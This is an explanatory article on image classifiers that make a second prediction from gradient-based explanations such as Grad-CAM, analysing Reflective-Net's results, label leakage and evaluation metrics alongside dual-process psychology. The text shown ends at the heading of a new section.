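# Fast and Slow Thinking in Neural Networks: Classifiers That Reflect on Gradient-Based Explanations

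## Fast and slow thinking, image classifiers and explanations from gradients

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which normally compute the label from the pixels in a single pass. Since about 2020, a few researchers have built classifiers that work in two stages. An ordinary trained network, the first-stage classifier, makes a quick prediction. The system then works backwards through that network to compute gradients, which measure how a score would change if some quantity in the network changed. It uses these gradients to explain the prediction or an alternative to it. A second-stage classifier takes the explanation, with or without the original picture, and gives the final answer.

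The two main designs are Reflective-Net, whose second stage receives the image and an explanation, and Introspective Learning, whose second stage receives gradients for every label. Most of the experiments use small image classifiers. The open question is whether the second stage makes a classifier more reliable or easier for people to understand.

The idea of a quick answer followed by a slower second look comes from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made it famous.

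### Fast and slow thinking in people

Kahneman calls the quick, effortless mode of thought System 1 and the slow, effortful mode System 2. This distinction is older than his book. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) date the modern theories of reasoning built on the distinction, called dual-process theories, to the 1970s and 1980s.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes a problem on which fast and slow thinking can give different answers. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. You choose a tray, draw one marble, and win a prize if it is red. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, yet people often pick the large tray. On the dual-process reading, they instantly favor the tray with more red marbles, and many never make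 the effort to work out the ratio.

Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, hold a version of the theory that they call default-interventionist, in which fast processing produces a default answer that slow processing may or may not replace. In the main rival version, both kinds of processing run in parallel and any conflict is settled at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would have to wait for the slow one before anything could be settled, and that slow thinking draws on a resource too scarce to use all the time.

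Evans and Stanovich define the two kinds of thinking more by their use of working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information, than by their speed. They use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing because "system" suggests exactly two pieces of machinery in the brain. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its stimulus appears, and it makes almost no demand on working memory. A Type 2 process uses working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", which means considering a supposition while keeping it separate from one's beliefs. Speed and error are typical of Type 1 processing but don't define it. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame intuition for all bad thinking, because intuition does well where practice has tied it to useful cues, and deliberation can introduce its own biases.

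On this account, whether people engage in slow thinking depends on the difficulty and novelty of the problem, their motivation, their general habit of checking intuitions, and the "feeling of rightness" that comes with their first answer. People who feel sure of an intuitive answer spend less time reconsidering it and change it less often. This holds even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so people can fail to reconsider an answer when doing so would help.

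Some of the better evidence concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich report, participants accepted this invalid argument 71% of the time: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. They accepted an equally invalid argument with the absurd conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people only 10% of the time. Later experiments put people under time pressure or gave them something to memorise while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell and belief bias rose, as one would expect if these conditions disabled a slow corrective process but left a fast one intact. If they had merely made the task harder, one would expect more guessing.

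### The dispute over the number two

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, reject outright the division of mental processes into two types. In the popular version of the theory, one type is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient. In a follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they restate their argument that nobody has shown these properties occur together, that there are good reasons to think they do not, and that the properties themselves are incoherent. They conclude that psychologists should abandon the typology.

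Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that the criticism applies only to a list of features that current theorists have already given up. They argued that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. In their letter, Melnikoff and Bargh object that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, and so makes no theory. They add that the defenders still list the features together in their own papers, and they quote several of these.

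The point about predictions is a good one against a bare dichotomy, but Evans and Stanovich (2013) do make specific predictions. They predict, for instance, that a memory load will damage some answers and spare others, and that cognitive ability will help only where a problem needs hard abstract reasoning. The popular view that fast thinking is also unconscious, automatic and mistaken looks hard to defend. An older worry, raised in *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, is that their default-interventionist model ends up looking much like the single-process account they oppose.

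De Neys calls his argument "completely orthogonal" to the question of whether there are one or two types of process, though he is sometimes read as another critic of the division. He first challenges exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce certain answers. Early experiments seemed to support it, but later replications often found no effect, and the effects that survive are small. In one meta-analysis he cites, limiting deliberation raised the share of cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. He then turns to the switch, the mechanism that moves a person from intuition to deliberation, and argues that the leading accounts of it fail because they presuppose exclusivity. If only slow thought can produce the correct answer to the marble problem, then before slow thought starts the wrong answer has nothing to conflict with, and it is unclear what would trigger the switch.

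### Four features to look for in a network

The default-interventionist theory is specific enough to compare an architecture with. It has four parts that an engineer could copy or leave out:

1. A fast default answer, available before any slow work starts.
2. A slow process that differs in kind from the fast one, and is more than a second helping of the same computation.
3. A trigger, which settles whether the slow process runs at all on a given input.
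4. The power to override, so that the slow process can replace the first answer.

Any classifier whose first stage is an ordinary network has the first feature almost automatically. The second is harder to establish. Computing gradients for a class that the network did not predict somewhat resembles supposition ("suppose this were a cat: what would have to change?"), which Evans and Stanovich put at the centre of slow thought. But it does so only loosely, and nothing in a backward pass corresponds to the limits of working memory. A system that runs its second stage on every input has no trigger. One can measure overriding by counting how often the final label differs from the first, and how often the change is for the better.

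A two-stage classifier could work well even if human minds don't think in two stages, and a close resemblance to human thought is not evidence that the classifier works.

In 2025 and 2026, "System 2" in machine learning mostly refers to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models*, liken plain language models to System 1 and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to System 2. In their example, a reasoning model uses 1,248 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a primary-school arithmetic problem that its plain counterpart answers in 30. But usage varies, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, counts ordinary language models as System 2 too, keeping "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Classifiers that reflect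 on gradients are a separate and much smaller line of work. Their slow stage writes no text and requires a backward pass, which a reasoning model does not need in order to answer.

### What an image classifier computes

A network receives a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a grid of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional network, the standard design in this literature, slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of adjustable numbers, called weights, covering perhaps 3 by 3 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. It then usually sets negative totals to zero, a step called ReLU. The results form a new grid, the filter's feature map, whose numbers are called activations. Activations are high where the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge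 or a patch of green.

Each layer after the first applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer before it. Later layers tend to have more maps, on coarser grids, and their filters respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or an ear. Near the end, the network condenses its last feature maps into a single list of numbers, called the penultimate activations. The last layer takes a different weighted sum of these numbers for each class to produce the class scores, called logits.

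Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes $j$. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, usually defined as the probability of the predicted class, is 0.84. The full computation from pixels to probabilities is called the forward pass.

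During training, a loss function measures how badly the output for each picture fits the correct label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.17 if the picture shows a cat and about 2.17 if it shows a dog. The backward pass, or backpropagation, then applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the loss towards the input, which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every quantity along the way. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of pictures.

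After training, an image classifier ordinarily needs only the forward pass. Classifiers that answer twice also run the backward pass on new pictures, without changing the first-stage classifier's weights, and keep the gradients as data. Since the correct label of a new picture is unknown, the designer has to choose which class's logit or loss to send backwards. This class, called the explained class, can be the one the network predicted or any other.

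### Three gradients and one heatmap

One backward pass can compute gradients with respect to three things, and the choice among them largely determines the kind of explanation produced.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input has one number for each colour value of each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in the example. Each number is the rate at which the score would change if that colour value increased slightly. *Robust Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2024), a tutorial by the researchers behind Introspective Learning, describes these gradients as pixel-level importance scores. It adds that localisation "remains an issue", meaning that maps of these scores are poor at showing where the object is.

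Gradients with respect to activations have the shape of the layer where backpropagation stops. They concern features, and can show, for example, whether a stronger response from the wheel filter at a given spot would raise the score for "truck". Weights store what the network learned in training, so gradients with respect to them describe how the network itself would have to change for the explained class to fit the picture better. A last layer that connects 512 penultimate activations to 10 classes has 5,120 of these gradient values, and they don't correspond to positions in the picture.

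All three are local. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change and can be wrong about a large one, such as removing the ear.

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses gradients with respect to activations and turns them into a heatmap. The usual choice of layer is the last convolutional one. Write $A^k$ for the layer's $k$-th feature map and $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation at row $i$ and column $j$. The method first computes a weight for each map:

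$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The fraction inside the sums is the gradient of class $c$'s logit with respect to one activation. Adding these up over all positions and dividing by the number of positions, $Z$, gives the average. So $\alpha_k^c$ is a single number for how strongly, and in which direction, feature $k$ bears on class $c$. The heatmap is then

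$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and sets negative totals to zero, leaving only the positions that count in favour of the class. The layer's grid is coarser than the picture, so the method finally stretches the result to the picture's size and lays it on top.

A toy case with two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid shows what the heatmap keeps and loses. The first map has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, with an average gradient of 0.5. The second has a 2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, with an average gradient of −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right, and ReLU turns the −2 into zero. The resulting heatmap has one bright corner. It does not show that the second feature counted against the class, or which feature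 produced the bright corner. With hundreds of feature maps, far more information is lost. This may not matter to a person glancing at the picture, but it might matter to a second network that has to work from the explanation. Researchers also dispute how far such heatmaps reflect what a network computes.

Changing what is explained about the class makes it possible to answer other questions. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe plain Grad-CAM as answering "Why P?", for example why the network labels a dog a bullmastiff. They use Contrast-CAM to explain why the label is bullmastiff rather than boxer. It follows the same procedure as Grad-CAM but replaces the logit with a loss between the predicted class and the contrast class. In one traffic-sign example, a straight bottom-left edge is enough to rule out a stop sign. The tutorial marks some of the contrastive maps as not interpretable by humans.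 AlRegib and Prabhushankar still value these maps because they think a trained network holds information about a flamingo even when the only picture available is of a spoonbill.

### Measuring reliability

The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, so accuracy on them tends to overstate how well the classifier does on other pictures. Under distribution shift, the pictures in use differ from the training pictures, but the set of possible labels stays the same. A typical test adds blur, noise or artificial fog to ordinary test photographs. If a network scores 95% on the clean photographs and 70% on the blurred ones, a second stage that raises the 70% to 75% is useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy on the clean photographs.

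Accuracy ignores confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% of its labels are correct. Expected calibration error measures how far it falls short of that. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

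$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

For example, suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins. The low bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, and 20 are correct, so accuracy is 0.50 and differs from confidence by 0.10. The high bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 are correct, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Without bins, the gap would be only 0.05, since average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.65. The classifier would look better calibrated than it is because underconfidence in the low bin partly cancels overconfidence in the high bin.

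A lower calibration error is better, but a low value alone doesn't show that a classifier is accurate. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every picture the same label with 10% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero. The error also depends on the number of bins, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that the training data did not contain, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. None of the network's labels is correct for such an input, so the best the system can do is flag it. Detection methods compute a score for each input, often the network's confidence, and flag inputs that score below a threshold. Two metrics summarise how well the score separates out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones.

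The first, AUROC, is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of foreign inputs wrongly accepted, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn familiar input scores higher than a randomly drawn foreign one. If two familiar inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two foreign ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the familiar input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

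The second figure, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of foreign inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar ones. With 1,000 of each, if 300 foreign inputs pass along with 950 familiar ones, the rate is 30%. Unlike with AUROC, lower is better. A detector may rank most pairs correctly, and so have a high AUROC, but still let many foreign inputs through at the 95% mark because a handful of familiar pictures score very low and bring the threshold down.

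## Training a second classifier on an image and its explanation

Schneider and Vlachos (2020) introduced the Reflective-Net design in a preprint. In the peer-reviewed version, Schneider and Vlachos (2023) changed the formula for the explanation and the experimental setup, and some of the results also changed considerably. They do not claim to reproduce human reasoning.

### From the first answer to the second

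To build the system, Schneider and Vlachos train two networks and run a batch of backward passes in between.

1. They train an ordinary classifier, which becomes the first stage. They use small versions of two standard convolutional designs: VGG, a plain stack of layers, and ResNet, which adds shortcuts that let a signal skip some of them.
2. For every training picture, they choose up to three classes to explain: the correct class, the class that the first stage predicts, and a class drawn at random from the full list. For each one, they run a backward pass from its logit down to a chosen layer and turn the gradients into an explanation.
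3. They store these explanations and never recompute them. Even the randomly drawn class stays the same for a given picture from start to finish, which saves computing time.
4. They build the second-stage classifier, which has the same design as the first plus two extra convolutional layers. The explanation passes through the two extra layers, and their output joins the feature maps of the explained layer as additional maps on the same grid. The layers after that point work from both the picture and the explanation.
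5. They train the second stage on the pictures and their correct labels. Each time a picture comes up, one of its stored explanations, picked at random, goes in with it.

Given a new image, the first stage predicts a class, a backward pass produces an explanation for that class, and the second stage uses the image and this single explanation to make the final prediction. The system needs both networks because the explanations always come from the original first stage. If the second stage began as a copy of the first, the explanations describe the network as it was before its second round of training.

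The system lacks the trigger, one of the four features listed earlier, because its second stage runs on every image. Once trained, it also doesn't try out alternatives. Its training includes explanations of wrong classes, but in use it explains only the class that the first stage predicted. Schneider and Vlachos acknowledge this and describe reflection as mainly a way to help the network generalise.

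### Explanations with several channels

Standard Grad-CAM would compress the explained layer into a single heatmap. Schneider and Vlachos keep more of it. They weight each feature map by its average gradient, as Grad-CAM does, but then divide the $K$ maps into $d$ equal groups and add up the maps only within each group:

$$R_i^c = \sum_{k=iK/d}^{(i+1)K/d-1} \alpha_k^c A^k, \qquad i = 0, \dots, d-1$$

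Here $A^k$ and $\alpha_k^c$ are Grad-CAM's feature maps and weights, with the maps numbered from zero, and $R_i^c$ is channel $i$ of the explanation for class $c$. Each channel has the same spatial size as the explained layer and sums $K/d$ weighted maps. Setting $d = 1$ gives the ordinary heatmap before ReLU, while with $d = K$ each channel is a single feature map multiplied by its weight. The middle layer of the VGG has 128 feature maps, so with 32 channels, each would sum four maps.

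At one location in a layer with four feature maps, the weights for "cat" might be 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, and all four activations might be 2. The products are then 2, 1, −2 and −1. A single channel sums them to 0, the same value as at a location where no feature is active. Two channels give (3, −3), which shows that the first two features count for "cat" and the last two against it. The preprint applied ReLU to the result, which would turn (3, −3) into (3, 0) and lose the evidence against the class. The journal version drops this step.

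The grouping is arbitrary because the order of a network's feature maps has no meaning. If the same four weights had been in the order 1, −1, 0.5, −0.5, two channels would have given (0, 0). More channels make such cancellation less likely.

### How much the second stage gains

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In the preprint, a VGG on CIFAR-100 gained 2.16 percentage points when the second stage received explanations of the predicted class, and 17.0 points when it received oracle explanations, which explain the correct class and are supplied at test time. The preprint also included a noise control, which replaced the explanations with random numbers and changed nothing else. This control gave no gain, so the 2.16 points seemed to come from the explanations.

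The journal results are weaker. The same network on the same images gains 1.0 point with explanations of the predicted class and 2.2 points with oracle explanations, but this time it also gains with noise. Schneider and Vlachos attribute the gain from noise to retraining. Training makes large changes to the weights at first and small ones later, and a network that repeats this cycle often improves, whatever else it receives as input.

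Their figures allow a comparison of four pairings. All columns except the first are in percentage points, and the two middle columns show the change from the first stage alone.

| Pictures and network | First-stage accuracy | With explanations | With noise | Gain over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 59.0% | +2.2 | +1.4 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 57.3% | +1.0 | +0.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86.8% | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
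| CIFAR-10, VGG | 84.7% | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | +0.92 | +0.40 | 0.52 |

The remaining gap averages about half a point, or some 50 more correct answers per 10,000 pictures. Each figure is an average over seven networks, whose results typically differ by a few tenths of a point. By a rough calculation from that spread, the 0.1-point gap for VGG on CIFAR-100 could easily be chance, while the other three gaps are probably real. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, however, most of the gap comes from noise lowering accuracy. Adding the second stage raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.2 points with ResNet and 0.4 with VGG.

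The result for VGG on CIFAR-100 changed the most between the two versions. In the first, the explanation gave a gain of 2.16 points and noise gave none. In the second, the gain from the explanation was 0.1 points larger than the gain from noise. The versions differ in more than one respect, so the second set of experiments is not a failed replication of the first. Still, the later figure is safer to use because it comes from the peer-reviewed work.

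Schneider and Vlachos also tried three other collections. With ResNet, the gains were 0.6 points on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), 0.2 on SVHN (house numbers) and 2.3 on TinyImageNet, which has larger photographs and more classes. With VGG, they were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The paper concludes that reflection helps most on hard collections where the first stage does badly, and the ResNet figures fit this. But it reports no noise runs for these three collections. On CIFAR-100, noise alone accounted for 1.4 of ResNet's 2.2 points, so a similar share of the TinyImageNet gain may come from retraining.

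They ran all of these experiments without data augmentation, the common practice of training on flipped, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each picture. They describe their own method as a form of augmentation, since one picture appears in training with several different explanations. Ordinary augmentation might therefore provide some of the same benefit with much less computation, and the experiments don't show how much of the half-point gain would remain if it were used.

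### Why one explanation per picture fails

The choice of classes to explain in training had the largest effect. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, Schneider and Vlachos report these changes in accuracy from the first stage's 59.0%:

| Classes explained in training | Predicted class explained at test | Correct class (oracle) | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.0 | +24.4 | −25.8 |
| Predicted | −1.0 | +24.6 | −25.1 |
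| Correct, predicted | −0.9 | +24.6 | −25.4 |
| Random | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct, random | +2.7 | +8.4 | +0.8 |
| Correct, predicted, random | +2.2 | +9.3 | −0.4 |

A second stage trained only on explanations of the correct class is a percentage point less accurate than the first stage in normal use. Its accuracy rises to about 83% with oracle explanations and falls to about 33% with explanations of random classes. It has learned to infer the class from the explanation and uses the image too little.

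In a more extreme case from the preprint, a VGG on CIFAR-10 that trained only on correct-class explanations gained 17.0 points of accuracy with an oracle and lost 82.9 with random explanations. The two results are 99.9 points apart, so accuracy must have been almost 100% in the first case and almost zero in the second. The network therefore chose the explained class practically every time, almost regardless of the image.

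During training, the explained class is always the correct one, so the second stage can classify every image correctly by copying it, and nothing in training forces it to use other information. At test time, the explained class is the first stage's prediction, which is correct 59% of the time for this ResNet. A second stage that copies this prediction can't be more accurate than the first.

Training on explanations of the predicted class fails in the same way, probably because the first stage's predictions are hardly ever wrong on the training pictures. In the one case whose learning curves Schneider and Vlachos show, VGG on CIFAR-10, the first stage ends up classifying its training pictures with 100% accuracy, so the explanations of its predictions for those pictures are nearly always explanations of the correct class. This would account for the first three rows of the table being almost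 identical. Computing the explanations on pictures that the first stage had not trained on would have exposed the second stage to real mistakes, but the method uses the training pictures.

Mixing in explanations for a random class removes the shortcut, so the second stage has to check the explanation against the picture. With equal numbers of correct and random explanations, the explained class is right about half the time, and with all three kinds it is right about two thirds of the time. Both mixtures produce gains in normal use. The network trained with fewer correct explanations depends less on them, since it gains less from oracle explanations and does better with random ones.

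A network trained only on explanations of random classes learns to ignore explanations. Its accuracy is the same whichever class the system explains at test time, and its gain of 1.5 points is almost the same as the 1.4 from noise. Schneider and Vlachos also attribute this gain to retraining. They call the gains from random explanations consistent, but in their own CIFAR-10 results, training this way lowered ResNet's accuracy by 0.7 points and VGG's by 4.0.

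Even the best mixture trains the second stage on the wrong kind of mistake. A random wrong class is usually implausible, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat, and is easy to reject from the picture alone. The first stage's actual mistakes are more often plausible, such as "dog". If the training explanations include almost none of these, the second stage learns to reject implausible classes but gets little training on the mistakes it will encounter in use. This may be one reason the gains are small.

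### Depth, layer and starting weights

Schneider and Vlachos tested explanations with 1, 4, 32 and 128 channels. The respective gains in normal use were 0.4, 0.9, 2.2 and 2.6 points for ResNet on CIFAR-100, and 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4 points for VGG. A single heatmap is therefore of little use to a second network. It did worse than noise on all four pairings and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.29 points. Schneider and Vlachos observed that heatmaps tend to highlight the centre of the picture whatever the class, while deeper explanations carry information about particular features.

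More channels don't always help. On CIFAR-10, the VGG gained 0.4 points with 32 channels but lost 1.5 with 128. The suggested cause is overfitting, since a very detailed explanation may contain patterns that occur in a few training pictures and don't carry over to new ones. The default is 32 channels, or 64 for the larger networks used on TinyImageNet.

The choice of layer matters less. Averaged over the four pairings, the gain was 0.36 points from explaining a middle layer, 0.99 from a higher layer, and 1.06 from both. Schneider and Vlachos suggest that later layers hold features more specific to one class, which makes a mismatch between the image and the explanation easier to detect. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the default layer for VGG. The text names the middle layer, but the default result on CIFAR-100, a gain of 1.0, is close to the 1.1 reported for the higher layer and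 well above the 0.3 for the middle one.

The second stage can start from the first stage's trained weights (fine-tuning) or from random weights. The average gain was 0.92 points with either option. From random weights, ResNet gained 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, while VGG gained 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and lost 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The runs from random weights are some of the better evidence for the method, because their gains cannot come from training the same network for a second round.

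The second classifier does get information from another network through the explanation. Two networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, and averaging their outputs is often more accurate than using either one alone. The explanation may be an indirect way of combining two classifiers. One could test this by giving the second classifier the first one's logits instead of the explanation.

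### How an explanation gives away its class

Grad-CAM's weights depend on the class being explained, so the explanation alone can be enough to identify that class. In the earlier example with four feature maps, suppose the weights for "dog" are −1, −0.5, 1 and 0.5, the negatives of those for "cat". With the same activations, the two-channel explanation is (3, −3) for "cat" and (−3, 3) for "dog". A second stage can learn to associate a positive first channel with the label "cat" without using the image at all. Having more channels makes an explanation more useful, but it also makes its class easier to identify. With only one channel, both explanations in this example would be 0, and the second stage could not use them to tell the classes apart.

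Researchers call this label leakage, and they have studied it mainly as a problem in testing explanation methods. One popular test blanks out the pixels that an explanation marks as important, trains a new classifier on what remains, and checks how far accuracy falls. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, point out that the blank area can itself reveal the label. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the blank area sits where the object was, and the new classifier can answer correctly from its position. Rong and colleagues separate the information in the remaining pixel values from the information in the shape of the blank area, and show that the shape can distort the test result.

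*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) analyses systems in which one network learns to select the parts of an input that matter and another predicts the label from the selection. If the classes are unambiguous and don't outnumber the input features, the first network can encode the label in its choice of a single feature. For example, it could select the first pixel for "cat" and the second for "dog", whatever those pixels contain. Reflective-Net is less vulnerable to this because it computes its explanations with a fixed formula that isn't trained to encode the label. But its second classifier is trained on those explanations and can learn to use any information about the label they reveal.

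In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) found that the label can also leak through methods that rank the parts of an input by their importance for a chosen class. If that class is the correct one, the top-ranked parts can predict the label better than the whole input does, because the methods rank evidence against that class low. In their example, a patient's hospital notes imply a 55% chance of readmission. Leaving out the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise the estimate to 80%.

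They tested seven such methods, including Grad-CAM, on heart recordings, retina photographs and discharge notes, but did not apply Grad-CAM to the notes. When explaining the correct class, many of the methods selected parts of the input that scored better than the full input. Either label leakage or imperfect estimation could cause this. Methods that provably cannot leak the label on average also exceeded the full-input score, but by less, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

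The same work explains why oracle results and ordinary results differ in kind. The first stage computes its prediction from the input, so an explanation of the predicted class depends on nothing but the input and the fixed network. Jethani and colleagues prove that such an explanation cannot leak the correct label on average. For Reflective-Net, one can write the point in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With $X$ for the picture, $R$ for the explanation and $C$ for the correct class,

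$$I(X, R;\, C) = I(X;\, C) + I(R;\, C \mid X)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the explanation adds once the picture is known. It is zero if the system explains the predicted class, because the picture already determines the explanation. With an oracle it can be greater than zero, because the correct label went into making the explanation. An explanation of the predicted class can still help, because no real network extracts all the information in a picture, and the explanation may make some of it easier to use.

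Jethani and colleagues prove that an explanation of the predicted class can also mislead, by making that class look more likely than it is. In a two-stage classifier, this would make the final answer overconfident and so increase calibration error. The Reflective-Net experiments measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether this happens.

The correct answer can leak into the input whenever a classifier is trained on class-specific explanations. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) convert malicious programs into images, compute Grad-CAM heatmaps and classify the programs from features of the heatmaps. They report a test accuracy of 77.7% over 17 malware families, against an earlier best of 75.0%. Their method computes each heatmap for the program's true family. If they did this for the test programs too,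 the correct answer leaked into the input, and the 77.7% is an oracle result that nobody could reproduce on programs of unknown family. The effect of the leak would probably be modest, since oracle explanations with a single channel added only 0.7 points with ResNet and 0.3 with VGG for Reflective-Net on CIFAR-100.

### What the oracle figures can show

Schneider and Vlachos take the oracle gains as a sign that the right explanation corrects faulty perception. Suppose the first stage classifies a horse as a cat because the feature for a horse's head responded only weakly. An explanation for "horse" indicates that this feature should have been strong, and the second stage can make up for the weak response. They add that oracle gains often exceed 15 points. In the journal's figures, only ResNet on CIFAR-100 has gains that large, in four settings. In three of those, the second stage did worse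 than the first in normal use.

The repair account may be right, but a much simpler one predicts the same results. The second stage might treat the explanation as a hint about the label and nothing more. On CIFAR-10, with all three kinds of explanation in training, the hint names the correct class about 70% of the time and each of the nine wrong classes about 3.3% of the time. Suppose that a picture shows a cat, and that from the picture alone the second stage would give "dog" a probability of 0.60, "cat" 0.39 and "truck" 0.01. If it combines picture and hint by multiplying probabilities, as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence, the outcome depends on the hint as follows:

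- The hint "cat", which an oracle would give, yields 0.39 × 0.70 = 0.273 for "cat" and 0.60 × 0.033 = 0.02 for "dog". The answer changes to "cat", which is correct.
- The hint "truck", an unlucky random draw, yields 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 for "truck" and leaves "dog" ahead at 0.02. The answer stays wrong, but the hint has done no extra damage.
- The hint "dog", which the first stage gives if it made the same mistake, yields 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for "dog" and 0.013 for "cat". The answer stays wrong, and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.60 to about 0.97.

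This account matches the last row of the table for ResNet on CIFAR-100, which shows a large gain with the oracle, hardly any loss with random classes, and a small gain in normal use. It assumes only that the second classifier can read a class from the explanation, not that the explanation repairs features. It also explains why the gain in normal use is small. When the first stage is wrong, its explanation usually favours a class that the image already seemed to support.

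The oracle figures show that the explanation identifies the explained class and that the second stage uses this information. The gap between oracle and random explanations is therefore a convenient measure of how much the second stage depends on it. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, the gap grows from 0.5 points with one channel to 1.2 with four, 9.7 with 32 and 16.2 with 128. The gain in normal use rises only from 0.4 to 2.6 points over the same range, so the added channels mostly contribute information about which class the system is explaining.

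The oracle figures can't show what a better version of Reflective-Net would achieve, because supplying the explanation of the correct class requires knowing the answer, and a system that knew the answer could output it and score 100%. But a low oracle figure can indicate that the second stage makes almost no use of its explanations. This seems to have happened with VGG on TinyImageNet, where accuracy changed by −0.2 points with the oracle, +0.4 with the predicted class and −0.6 with a random one, all within the spread between networks.

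### Training speed and computing cost

The second stage also learns faster. In Schneider and Vlachos's learning curves for VGG on CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned second stage starts more than 20 points ahead of an ordinary network in training accuracy. A second stage that starts from random weights has a smaller lead. All of the networks reach 100% training accuracy once the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is lowered, but the second stage keeps an advantage in test accuracy.

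Much of the early lead has ordinary causes. A fine-tuned network has already been fully trained once. For a network that starts from scratch, about 70% of the explanations it sees on CIFAR-10 point to the correct class, so it could classify most training images correctly by using the explanation before it had learned much about images. This label leakage would be expected to speed up progress on the training images, so faster progress doesn't show that the network learns to recognise objects any sooner.

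Schneider and Vlachos caution that fewer training steps don't necessarily mean less computation. They train the first stage for 150 passes through the data and the second for 75, a total of 225, and producing the explanations takes up to three more backward passes per training picture. Once trained, the system needs a forward pass through the first stage, a partial backward pass and a forward pass through the second stage to classify each picture, roughly two to three times the computation of an ordinary classifier. They list the computation needed for gradients as a limitation of the method. Flipping or rotating a picture, by comparison, takes almost no computation.

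## Classifying from the gradients of every possible answer

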